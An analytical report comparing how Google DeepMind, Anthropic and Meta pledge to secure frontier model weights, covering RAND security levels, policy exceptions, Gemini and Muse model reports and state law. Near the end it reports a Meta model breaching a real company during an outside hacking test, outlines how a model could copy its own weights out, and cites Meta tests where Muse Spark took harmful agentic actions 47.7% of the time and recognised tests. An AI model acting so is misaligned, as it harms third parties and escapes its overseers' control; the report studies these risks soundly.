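| Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | RAND SL 4 |

For each row, the company recommended "security controls and detections at a level generally aligned with" the RAND level shown. For SL 4, it added that the protection "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

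In its announcement *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promised "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI". Linking capabilities to security levels was an advance, but three of the five capabilities got SL 2, which is below the first level above the status quo on the 2024 scale. The company had never said that these capabilities needed a higher level, so this doesn't prove that it lowered its standard.

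RAND had also listed concrete measures for reaching each level, but Google DeepMind adopted only the general principles. That was reasonable, because RAND had warned against treating the measures as a compliance standard, and security techniques change quickly. As a result, though, Google DeepMind says which attackers should be unable to steal model weights without listing the controls that would stop them. With no such list to compare with Google's systems, checking whether those attackers would fail would take something like a realistic simulated attack.

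### Why AI research received stronger protection

Google DeepMind planned weaker protection for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties than for one that accelerates AI research. It explained the difference largely by who would steal each model.

For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind accepted that a leak could be highly damaging. But the people this capability would help have few resources, so Google DeepMind thought they were unlikely to pose a substantial threat to the weights. SL 2 should be enough to keep them out.

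This has the same weakness as Anthropic's reason for excluding targeted state attacks, because a capable thief could pass the weights on. For example, SL 2 is not designed to stop a criminal syndicate, which could sell copies.

For cyberattacks, the company argued, as Anthropic did, that defenders could use the same skills as attackers. It therefore considered the net harm from a theft ambiguous and didn't think preventing it justified measures that would hold back innovation. This argument is weaker when a developer has withheld a model because of its hacking ability, since a thief would then have that ability while most defenders would not.

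AI research is different because the likely thieves are more capable. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that most of the threats it foresees in this area involve well-resourced actors, who are also best able to steal weights and afford the computers to exploit them. Such a thief could use the model to build a more powerful one, and so acquire the other abilities in the table. Google DeepMind thought that with a fully automated researcher this could happen quickly, and be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. It therefore recommended SL 4 despite expecting "substantial innovation costs".

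Each level therefore balances the harm a theft could do against the burden of preventing it. Google DeepMind quantified neither, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to assigning SL 3 to the weapons capability.

### How firm the levels were

Google DeepMind described each level as "the minimum appropriate level of security the field of frontier AI should apply". This states what it thinks every developer should do, but doesn't commit Google to doing it.

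Google DeepMind required a governance body to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk far enough, before a model that had reached a CCL could become generally available. It set no equivalent checkpoint for weight security. Since 2024, the company had softened its language about stopping, and it now wrote that if readily available mitigations might not be sufficient, its response "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. It had also dropped the fixed testing intervals and said only that it intended to test regularly.

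It gave two examples of reasons to change a recommended level. A model might be no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or the benefits of publishing its weights might outweigh the dangers.

The broadest condition was in the introduction, where Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt ...". It didn't say which organisations had to adopt them or how it would check. Read literally, the sentence could allow Google to set aside its own policy because of one careless competitor. But the company also wrote that its security might commonly exceed the recommended levels, so the condition doesn't show that it planned to do less.

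### Whether one company's security is worth much alone

Google DeepMind said it set this condition because some protections lose much of their social value if only some developers adopt them. As in Anthropic's case, a thief who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal an equally capable one from another.

Suppose a thief tries to steal equally capable models from three companies, and the attempts are independent. If the chances of success at the three companies are *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance of stealing at least one model is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

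| Chance of success at each company | Chance of getting at least one model |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 87.5% |
| 5%, 50%, 50% | 76.3% |
| 5%, 5%, 50% | 54.9% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 14.3% |

Google DeepMind was right that stronger security works far better when everyone adopts it. The first company to improve its security lowers the overall risk by about 11 percentage points, the second by 21 and the third by 41, even if all three spend the same amount. The first company also accepts slower research while its competitors do not.

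A company still has reason not to wait for the others. If all three wait, they stay in the top row, and they can reach the large gains at the bottom only after someone makes the smaller ones at the top. A company that has secured its own weights is also in a better position to ask competitors or governments for the same.

The calculation also assumes the models are equally capable, so it does not apply to a company whose model is well ahead. This matters especially for automated AI research, the capability on which Google DeepMind most wanted collective action, because the first developer to achieve it might pull further ahead.

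The calculation also wrongly treats one theft as being as bad as three. A government that steals a competitor's model will probably keep it secret. If a criminal group then steals Google's model, a new and perhaps more reckless actor gains its capabilities. The case for collective adoption is strongest when someone has already published equally capable weights.

Google DeepMind could have kept most of the benefit of its condition by narrowing it. It could have promised SL 3 for both AI research capabilities regardless of its competitors, and made only the more expensive step to SL 4 depend on what they did.

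### What changed in September 2025

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the sentence about adoption depending on other developers. The company still believed its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them", but presented this as a fact about the recommendations' benefits.

A new test for deciding whether a risk was acceptable again took other developers' behaviour into account. Security could pass if it reached the recommended level or if Google DeepMind "otherwise" judged it adequate, for example because it matched or exceeded the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. The company could also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the danger.

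Suppose Google trains a model that can automate AI research, for which the recommended level is 4, and a competitor protects a similar model at level 2. Google could also choose level 2 and call it adequate because it matches the competitor's. If the competitor had the same rule, it could justify level 2 by citing Google's, and neither company would have a reason under its policy to reach level 4. Google DeepMind did not say whether it would use the best-protected similar model or the worst-protected one for comparison. Competitors' inaction might have been a reason not to follow the policy under the February wording, but the September wording would let the company follow its policy and still fall short of the recommended level.

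The test was stricter in one way, because Google DeepMind exempted further development from its requirements for deployment safeguards but not from those for security. A model with inadequately protected weights could therefore fail the test for continued training as well as for release. Anthropic's 2025 policy made the same distinction. But Google DeepMind introduced its criteria with "for example" and no longer mentioned putting development on hold.

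It also changed what would trigger the levels. In February, a model reached the lower AI research level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. From September, the definition covered only models that had already been used this way, and it no longer included the example of a doubled rate. By the time a company can see that its research has accelerated, the model responsible may have been worth stealing for months. Google DeepMind sets earlier "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may soon reach a CCL, so the risk of protecting a model too late depends on how well those thresholds work.

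The company kept level 3 for accelerated research and gave a new argument against a higher level. It expected the acceleration to come from models built into larger systems and workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable. This argument is weaker if the thief is a rival laboratory, which may have similar systems of its own.

### Security level 2+

The main security change since then came in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. It raised the recommended security level for all the misuse capabilities, including harmful manipulation, which the company had added in September.

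| Capability | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | SL 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | SL 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | 2 | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | SL 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automating AI research | SL 4 | 4 | 4 |

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to the RAND scale. It adds to SL 2 measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and teams that look for intruders around the clock. Testers may also simulate attacks by well-resourced groups.

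This answers part of the objection about criminal syndicates selling stolen weights. RAND puts syndicates and insiders at SL3, so level 2+ is aimed at much the same attackers as level 3. But Google DeepMind mentions preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone, and preventing data exfiltration, only at level 3. At level 2+, a security team might catch an engineer who copies the files but may not be able to prevent the copying.

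Google DeepMind did not update its reasoning to match. For CBRN weapons, it still argues that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be as capable as the thieves RAND considers at SL3. That was an argument for staying at level 2 and gives no reason to add protections against stronger attackers. The company does not spell out the more persuasive reason, which is that someone else might steal the weights and pass them on.

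The revision covers unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft, and drops "for example" from the test of acceptable risk. It keeps the route through matching other developers. New "Tracked Capability Levels" cover less severe dangers but have no numbered security level, so the company only has to judge its protection adequate.

Google gave the change little publicity. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, version 3.1 was the only version without a press release. Google instead added a note to its announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The note does not mention level 2+. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July 2026.

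### What the Gemini reports disclose

Google DeepMind's models have come closest to a CCL in weapons and hacking. When the company tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CBRN level, though it later concluded that the model had not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, when the recommended level for that capability was SL 2. The company's rule for such uncertain cases is to "mitigate accordingly", but it did not say how well it had protected the weights in its later account of the episode.

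Gemini 3 Pro, which followed in November 2025, did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, though it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning experiments and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind had meanwhile revised its framework to be "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", so the two models were judged by different standards.

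Gemini 3 Pro did pass the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Google DeepMind gave it 12 hard challenges, each testing a skill that attackers need, such as exploiting a known flaw. It solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It then failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates complete, multi-stage attacks. The company took this as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL. Its score on AI research tasks was well below the alert threshold.

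By May 2026 little had changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's most generally capable model at the time, had reached no CCL and that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach one. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had passed the alert threshold for hacking, the company tested 3.5 Flash further in that area and found it below the CCL.

None of these results formally called for one of the recommended security levels, which apply once a model reaches a CCL. An alert is still a good moment to strengthen security, since the work takes time. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind promised to "continue to deploy mitigations" against cyber misuse, but its summary of results gave no security level for the weights. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card does not cover weight security. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes enhanced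 safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse by customers, which make the model harder to jailbreak but do not protect its weights from theft.

The framework does not require Google DeepMind to publish more. Google DeepMind says Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but does not promise to release the results. If a model reaches a CCL and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information, which may include its plans for reducing the risk, with the appropriate government authorities.

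## Which of the three is more specific when put to the same test?

Google DeepMind states how strong an attacker its security should stop, and Anthropic went further in 2025 by listing the attackers. Meta did neither. A pledge can also be vague about when protection must start or what happens if that protection isn't ready. The eight questions below cover the main points on which a company could fall short and still claim to have kept its pledge. An answer counts as specific if two careful readers with the same facts would agree on whether the company had complied.

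The table's 2025 answers are based on the versions METR compared that December: Meta's 1.1, Anthropic's 2.2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0. "Now" means Anthropic's policy since its 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's 3.1. An answer without a date applies to both versions.

| Question about weight security | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection? | A high or critical rating | A high or critical rating, based on tests before safeguards | 2025: a model passes a listed threshold, or Anthropic can't rule it out. Now: a model could help people with basic training make known weapons | A model reaches a listed Critical Capability Level |
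| Which attackers must it withstand? | No answer | Insiders and outsiders of unstated strength | 2025: listed groups, with listed exclusions. Now: no list, but protection at least as strong | 2025: those at RAND level 2, 3 or 4. Now: 2+, 3 or 4 |
| Which controls? | A limit on who has access | "Heightened access controls" | 2025: four criteria and an expected set of controls. Now: no list in the policy | 2025: goals only. Now: goals with some examples |
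| When must they be in place? | No answer | Before Meta considers deployment | 2025: at once, or an equivalent stopgap. Now: already in place | Before further development or deployment counts as acceptable |
| What exceptions? | Critical tier only: feasibility and cost | Critical tier only: feasibility and cost | 2025: a competitor passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards and creates serious risk. Now: details may change if protection stays as strong | Security that matches similar models, or an open release worth the risk |
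| Who decides? | "Senior-level decision-makers" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | 2025: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Now: Anthropic, which must brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company governance bodies |
| Who verifies? | No promised audit | No promised audit, but a published overview for each released model | 2025: planned audits, with independent tests. Now: the Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Now: penetration testing, with no promise to publish results |
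| What if protection falls short? | No answer | No answer | 2025: a stopgap or deletion, and no training of equally capable models. Now: no set rule | The risk may be unacceptable, with no set consequence |

Anthropic was clearly the most specific in 2025. It answered all eight questions, although its answers on controls and audits left it plenty of discretion. Google DeepMind was precise about triggers and attackers but vague about most other things. Meta's most specific terms were its limit on access and the lack of any exception for high-risk models.

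The current versions are closer in specificity. Anthropic's policy no longer includes its list of attackers, but the company has added some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, and the Trust can request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three whose current framework states how strong an attacker its security should stop. But it describes these levels as recommendations, which don't commit it to meeting them. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the recommendations, it said they would help identify where "the strongest efforts to curb exfiltration risk are needed". An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the company as committing to a higher standard for misuse risks, which is stronger than the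 company's own wording.

Meta called its 2026 framework more rigorous. On this test, it is more rigorous about who decides and what triggers protection, but not about which attackers the security should stop or what happens if the security is inadequate.

### Where Meta is stricter

Meta is stricter than Anthropic about hacking. Under both versions of Meta's framework, a model that contributes enough to a cyberattack is rated high risk, so its weights get extra security. Anthropic has never set a threshold for hacking.

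Meta also promises to secure high-risk models, with no exception for cost or competitors. Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security if it matches that of similar models, and Anthropic's 2025 policy had an exception for a reckless competitor. This difference has limited practical value because Meta does not say how much security its promise requires, which makes the promise easy to keep.

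In 2025, Meta's limit on access was tighter on its face than Google DeepMind's recommendation for a similar model. Meta would have restricted a high-risk weapons model to a core research team, while Google DeepMind recommended level 2, which had no comparable limit. Meta has since dropped that wording.

Reporting is the clearest current example. Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta promises to include an overview of its weight security, covering internal and external threats, in the report on each frontier model it releases. If it redacts something, it will explain why as far as it safely can.

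### A closed model that helps with a known weapon

Suppose a company has trained a model that it plans to offer only through its own app. Tests without safeguards show that the model gives science graduates serious help with a known biological weapon, probably enough to pass the company's threshold. The company then adds filters, and further tests show that customers can no longer get that help. The model's weights have been on the company's servers for two months. What must the company do to protect them?

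Under Meta's 2025 framework, the filters could have lowered the security requirement. Before they were added, the model would probably have been high-risk, which meant access limited to a core research team and protections against theft. Meta planned to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, but wrote only that security for a moderate model would "depend on the release strategy". It did not say whether the high-tier protections would continue once the filters worked, as they should, since filters don't stop a thief.

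Meta has largely fixed this. In 2026, its officers assign the tier based on tests that typically use a version of the model without safeguards, and the tier determines the security measures. Good filters would therefore allow Meta to launch the model, but it would still need heightened access controls and protections against theft. The framework still only requires Meta to have these in place before it considers deployment, so it doesn't specify what should have protected the weights during those two months.

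Meta is much more exact about the filters than about the weights. Its example of an acceptable result is safe responses or refusals to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test of information that could support biological weapons development. The threshold falls to 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks to bypass the safeguards. Meta may raise these thresholds for more dangerous models. It gives no comparable measure for theft, such as how long the weights should withstand a simulated attack.

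Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have applied even if the company had only suspected that the model passed the threshold. Anthropic could deploy or even store such a model only with ASL-3 safeguards in place, and after checking that it didn't need stronger ones. Before the tests, the weights might have had only baseline protection. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to give the model protections at least as strong as those of 2025, but no rule requires it to delete the weights if it doesn't.

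Google DeepMind would have recommended level 2 in 2025 and would recommend 2+ now. It promises a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment and other checks during development "as appropriate", so it might not have identified the danger until late in those two months. If the model had only reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan, usually centred on its recommended protections. If it judged the model still far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, it could raise the alert threshold instead.

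METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more definite pledge could look like. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and warned that the suggested measures might not be enough. The relevant tier covers models that significantly improve a non-expert's chances of using chemical or biological weapons to kill more than 100 people. A model is presumed to be in that tier if it performs about as well on biological risk tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developer must reach RAND SL3 before developing such a model and must not publish its weights.

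That would cover the two months, but the developer would have to predict the result of its own training, because by the time it had test results it would already have broken the rule. It would need to secure any training run that might plausibly reach the tier, including some that turn out to be harmless.

The texts give different answers for three possible thieves.

| Framework | Criminal syndicate | Engineer with access to the weights | State agency targeting the company |
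|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Meta, 2026 | In scope, standard unstated | In scope, standard unstated | In scope, standard unstated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Should fail | Excluded | Excluded |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Beyond level 2 | Beyond level 2 | Beyond level 2 |
| Google DeepMind, now | Added measures | Added measures | Beyond level 2+ |
| METR's example | Should fail | Should fail | Beyond SL3 |

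Anthropic could still say it had met its 2025 standard if the engineer in the middle column got past its two-person approval rule. Meta could probably say it had met its own standard if any of the three thieves succeeded, because it has never defined how well its security has to work.

### What outside comparisons measure

METR's comparisons are useful for finding the companies' exact words, but they can't be used to rank these three. METR checks whether each policy contains nine elements, such as weight security, conditions for halting development and a process for updates, but doesn't grade the passages it quotes. In December 2025, METR found all nine elements in the policies of Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On weight security, Meta's qualified sentence about critical models therefore counted the same as Anthropic's list of attackers and criteria.

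Even counting elements involves judgement. In March 2025, METR credited Meta with eight of the nine elements and left it out of the list of companies that specified when or how often they would test their models. By December, METR had added Meta to that list, although Meta's change log has no entry between February 2025 and April 2026. METR presumably read the same text differently or changed its criteria.

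The study that assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria took a more demanding approach, which can distinguish policies that METR's table treats alike. But its total score covers much more than weight security, so a company with a precise rule for its weights could still score badly for other reasons.

Both assessments date from 2025, and all three companies have since replaced the versions that METR compared in December. The assessments therefore apply to the 2025 columns in the first table. They don't show whether Meta has caught up, or how much specificity Anthropic's policy lost when the company removed its detailed standard.

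### Whether specificity is the right yardstick

A specific promise is easier to check, but specificity doesn't make the weights safer. Google DeepMind's 2025 level for weapons models was precise but fairly low, and a company with a vague policy might protect its weights very well.

Companies can also be specific in different ways. In the passages METR quotes, xAI claims that its security can stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", while Amazon lists a particular encryption standard, hardware security tokens for staff and isolated networks. An auditor could confirm Amazon's controls by inspecting them. Checking xAI's claim would require staging a realistic attack, but the result would be closer to what the public wants to know. Ideally a company would give both kinds of information.

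The risk of helping thieves doesn't justify Meta's silence about which attackers it aims to stop. Anthropic cited that risk when it published only a high-level description of its security plans in October 2024, but it still disclosed quite a lot, including simulated insider attacks and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. A company should keep secret the details that would help a thief much more, such as the location of the files, the settings that trigger an alarm or a list of unfixed flaws.

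A stronger argument is that details go out of date. Google DeepMind expects the measures needed for each security level "to evolve substantially", which is a good reason to set goals instead of listing products and settings. Meta reasoned similarly in 2025 when it tied its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes. It hoped this would make them "precise and somewhat durable", because the disasters it wanted to prevent would change less than AI models' capabilities.

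That has been partly right so far. Fourteen months later, Meta's three chemical and biological outcomes were nearly the same, except that one now included high-impact chemical weapons. But Meta had rewritten all three cyber outcomes around mass casualties or significant financial loss. Since even carefully chosen goals can need revision within two years, the sensible response is to put a date on a specific pledge and review it, as Meta does with its test scores. Meta published its refusal thresholds with a note that they might change. It could have published, with the same caveat, which attackers its weight security should withstand.

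Anthropic's record is the best evidence for the objection that a company can simply revise a precise pledge. Its first policy required it to test models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late, judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months. It concluded from its first year under the policy that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It narrowed its rule on insiders in 2025 and removed much of the remaining detail in 2026. By then, Anthropic had worked under the policy for more than two years and wanted to "improve the policy where necessary".

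Anthropic's precise promises let outsiders see what it had changed and question its reasons, though a sceptic could fairly conclude that the promises were firm only until they became inconvenient. A company that promises only to test "regularly" sets no deadline that it could miss by three days. Similarly, anyone can see that Meta removed its limit of "a small number of experts", but Meta could now double the number of people with access to a critical model without changing its promise of "heightened access controls".

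Specific standards are also harder to lower quietly when competitors lower theirs. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, Anthropic and Google, discusses this problem for risk thresholds. A fixed standard gives a clear benchmark but can put a careful developer at a disadvantage, while a standard based on what others are doing can lead to "risk creep". The same applies to weight security, where an outsider could in principle test whether Google meets level 2+, but could hardly test whether its security matches a competitor's when neither company publishes the details.

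California's Senate Bill 53 could discourage precision. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company that names the attackers it can stop gives regulators a specific claim to disprove. The law also requires these developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Meta's 2026 promise of a baseline against "exfiltration or tampering by internal and external threat actors" is almost the same in scope and wording, and it sets no standard for the baseline to meet. If regulators accept that description as sufficient, Meta and its competitors will have little legal reason to write anything more specific.

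## What can outsiders check about how Meta secures withheld models?

Since April 2026 Meta has published reports on its Muse models, so outsiders no longer have to judge its weight security from the framework alone. The reports cover models that customers use through Meta's products without access to the weights, but not models that Meta keeps entirely inside the company. They describe at length what the models can do and how often they refuse dangerous requests, but include less than a page on how Meta protects the weights.

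### Five measures in the Muse Spark report

In its report on Muse Spark, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control. The high rating triggered the framework's security terms for that tier, which are heightened access controls and protections against tampering and theft. A section called "Security Practices" lists five measures that give some idea of what those terms mean in practice.

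| Measure | What Meta says it does | What an outsider would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Central inventory | Tracks where weights are and how sensitive they are, from a model's inception until after its release, and looks for unregistered copies | How many copies exist, and how often the search finds one |
| Sensitivity scores | Scores checkpoints on several factors and applies stricter controls to higher scores | Which controls come with which score |
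| Access control | Limits access to weights, with preventive controls on reading and writing and layered defences | How many people can read the files, and whether one person can copy them alone |
| Detection and response | Monitors continuously for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, and investigates and contains incidents | Whether anyone has tested it with a simulated theft |
| Threat intelligence | Studies likely attackers and uses the findings to improve security | Which attackers Meta expects to stop |

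The first two measures go further than the framework, which doesn't require a tier's security measures until Meta considers deployment. If Meta scores checkpoints from the start and tightens controls as the scores rise, protection can increase before anyone assigns a tier. The search for unregistered copies is also sensible, because a researcher can easily leave a copy on a server that the security team doesn't know about.

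Scoring individual checkpoints also matters because a thief could misuse some more easily than others. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not had the training that teaches a model to refuse. A thief who took this version wouldn't have to train it to stop refusing, as they would with the public version. It should therefore have one of the highest scores in the inventory, but Meta doesn't give the score of any checkpoint.

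The other three measures are so general that most large technology companies could claim them. Anthropic has disclosed that it requires a second person to approve access to its weights and limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Meta may well do both, but readers can't tell from this section.

When Meta announced the reports in April, it promised to share "where our evaluations fell short" and the limitations it was still working on. It kept that promise on subjects other than security. In the Muse Spark report, it acknowledged that the model was easier to trick with persistent, adaptive attacks than some competitors' models, and that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found that the model was aware of being tested at the highest rate the group had seen in any model. In the security section, Meta acknowledges no weaknesses and mentions no outside tester.

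Outsiders have been able to examine Muse Spark's hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges at least once, but could not complete attacks from beginning to end. These results are useful independent evidence of how dangerous a stolen copy of the model might be, but not of how difficult it would be to steal one.

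### Tests that assume nobody steals the model

Under the 2026 framework, a model can be critical for chemical and biological risks if it could meaningfully contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, including through theft of its weights. Meta found direct evidence that Muse Spark had capabilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release harmful agents. Meta relied on refusals and user monitoring to make the model safe to deploy. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and would not be monitored, yet Meta rated the model high rather than critical.

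The rating is defensible if theft is unlikely, but that defense depends on the five measures in the table. Outsiders can't fully assess the rating without assessing those measures.

Meta's tests also left out "malicious fine-tuning scenarios" because Meta assumed that users had no access to the weights. A thief would have that access. Testing the helpful-only version covers some of this gap, since it shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but a well-resourced thief could also train the model on specialised data about weapons.

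The rating is also defensible if a stolen copy would add little to what attackers can already get. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of practical obstacles to an attack, where a higher score means a more capable model.

| Obstacles tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
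| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did about as well as Muse Spark overall, and someone who wanted help with a weapon could download it for free, which is much easier than breaking into Meta. This is probably the best reason not to worry too much about the theft of Muse Spark. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison without knowing what Model A is, and the same reasoning won't apply if Meta builds a model much more capable than every open one.

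### Later models and the same five measures

Meta has released several more closed models since April, and it has not announced a critical rating for any of them.

| Model | Rating before safeguards | What Meta disclosed about weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | High for chemical and biological risks | Five measures |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June | High for chemical and biological risks | The same measures |
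| Muse Spark 1.1, July | High for chemical and biological risks, and could not rule out high for cyber | The same measures |
| Muse Wonder, October | Could not rule out high for chemical and biological risks | Full safety report promised "soon" |

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents to reason for longer. Meta wrote two sentences on security, both referring back to the first report. That is reasonable, since this version differed mainly in how it worked on a question.

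Meta's brevity about weight security is harder to justify for Muse Spark 1.1. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 65.4% to 92.9% in the ten weeks between the two reports. Meta called cybersecurity the defining change in the model's dangerous capabilities and described new safeguards against misuse by customers, who could now build their own software around the model. But it again wrote only that it continued to use the same measures to secure the weights.

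Muse Spark 1.1 was still poor at long, realistic attacks. It succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on one such test, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so other models would have been more useful to thieves who wanted a hacking tool. Even so, Meta had said that it applied stricter controls to more sensitive checkpoints. It could have shown this system working, without helping a thief, by confirming that this model had a higher score than its predecessor and that its controls had become stricter.

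Meta released Muse Wonder to customers before publishing the full preparedness report, where the overview of weight security belongs. In its October announcement, Meta offered the model through its developer interface and its coding product, and said additional safety evaluations would follow. The framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows a short delay. Meta did publish a model card, and Help Net Security described its risk assessments for misuse and loss of control.

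### Why Meta kept some weights closed

Meta's assessment of Muse Spark shows why an open release would have been difficult in April, though Meta did not give this as its reason for keeping the model closed. Meta listed three kinds of safeguard for chemical and biological risks. Two of them, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring long-term behaviour for signs of a threat, depend on watching users, which Meta cannot do once people run the model on their own computers. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help highly skilled groups develop new biological weapons, because it considered this less relevant to a model available only in its own assistant.

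Meta has been more direct about Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, gave both security and performance as reasons for not opening the company's most advanced models.

Meta still publishes weights that it considers safe enough. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates moderate or lower for chemical and biological risks. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced their release under a new name on 15 October, about nine weeks later.

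That release was a bigger decision than the one on Muse Glimmer, because the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, had been high risk before safeguards. The framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain an open model, and to reduce the risk to moderate or lower despite them. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* says that the open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails. But on the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for further training of the model. Developers need these tools to adapt the model, but others can use them to try to undo the safety training.

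Outside researchers have the weights, so they can now test whether that training holds up, but they can't do this for Muse Wonder. Releasing a model's weights makes the model much easier to check, but by then theft no longer matters.

The open release also shows how little equipment a thief would need. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about eleven minutes. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. Muse Wonder may be larger, but a criminal group that stole a closed model the size of Muse Spark Open could run it without a data centre.

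### The August breach and the risk of theft

In August 2026 it emerged that a Meta model had breached another company during an outside test. This was a failure to contain the model's actions, not a failure to protect its weights.

In a typical test of hacking ability, the tester gives the model a task, and software runs the commands that the model writes in reply. If that software can reach the internet, commands meant for a practice target may hit a real company. The weight files stay where they are, so the model's developer can still shut it down, change its safeguards or refuse further tests, none of which it could do with a stolen copy.

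The five security measures control who can read, change or move the weights, so they would not have prevented the August breach and would not prevent another like it. The breach is also not evidence that Meta's weights are easy to steal. Preventing this kind of breach requires a sealed test network, limits on the tools the model can use, and someone who can stop the test quickly.

The two problems are still connected, because a model that can break into companies might help a thief break into the one that made it. The model might also try to copy its own weights. To do that, it would have to find the files, gain permission to read them and send hundreds of gigabytes out of the company unnoticed.

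Meta has published some evidence on whether its models would behave that way. In a test that gives a model opportunities to take harmful actions while working as an agent, Muse Spark took them 47.7% of the time, just below the 50% Meta gives as an example of an acceptable limit. Meta reported a rate of 1.1% for Muse Spark 1.1. It judged that neither model had the combination of abilities and tendencies that would make loss of control a high risk. The test situations were artificial, and Meta found that Muse Spark sometimes identified them as tests.

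In the Muse Spark report, Meta promised that for future models it would disclose relevant incidents from development or from deployments before release. Outsiders will be able to hold Meta to that promise if an incident has already become public some other way, but doing so will be much harder if only Meta knows about it.

### What the law requires

Three laws and one voluntary code relate to weight security. The code helps companies comply with one of the laws.

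| Rules | Duty on weight security | What the company must publish | Who enforces them | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | A safety framework, with reasons for major changes | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, after amendments | A safety framework | State attorney general, alongside a new oversight office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
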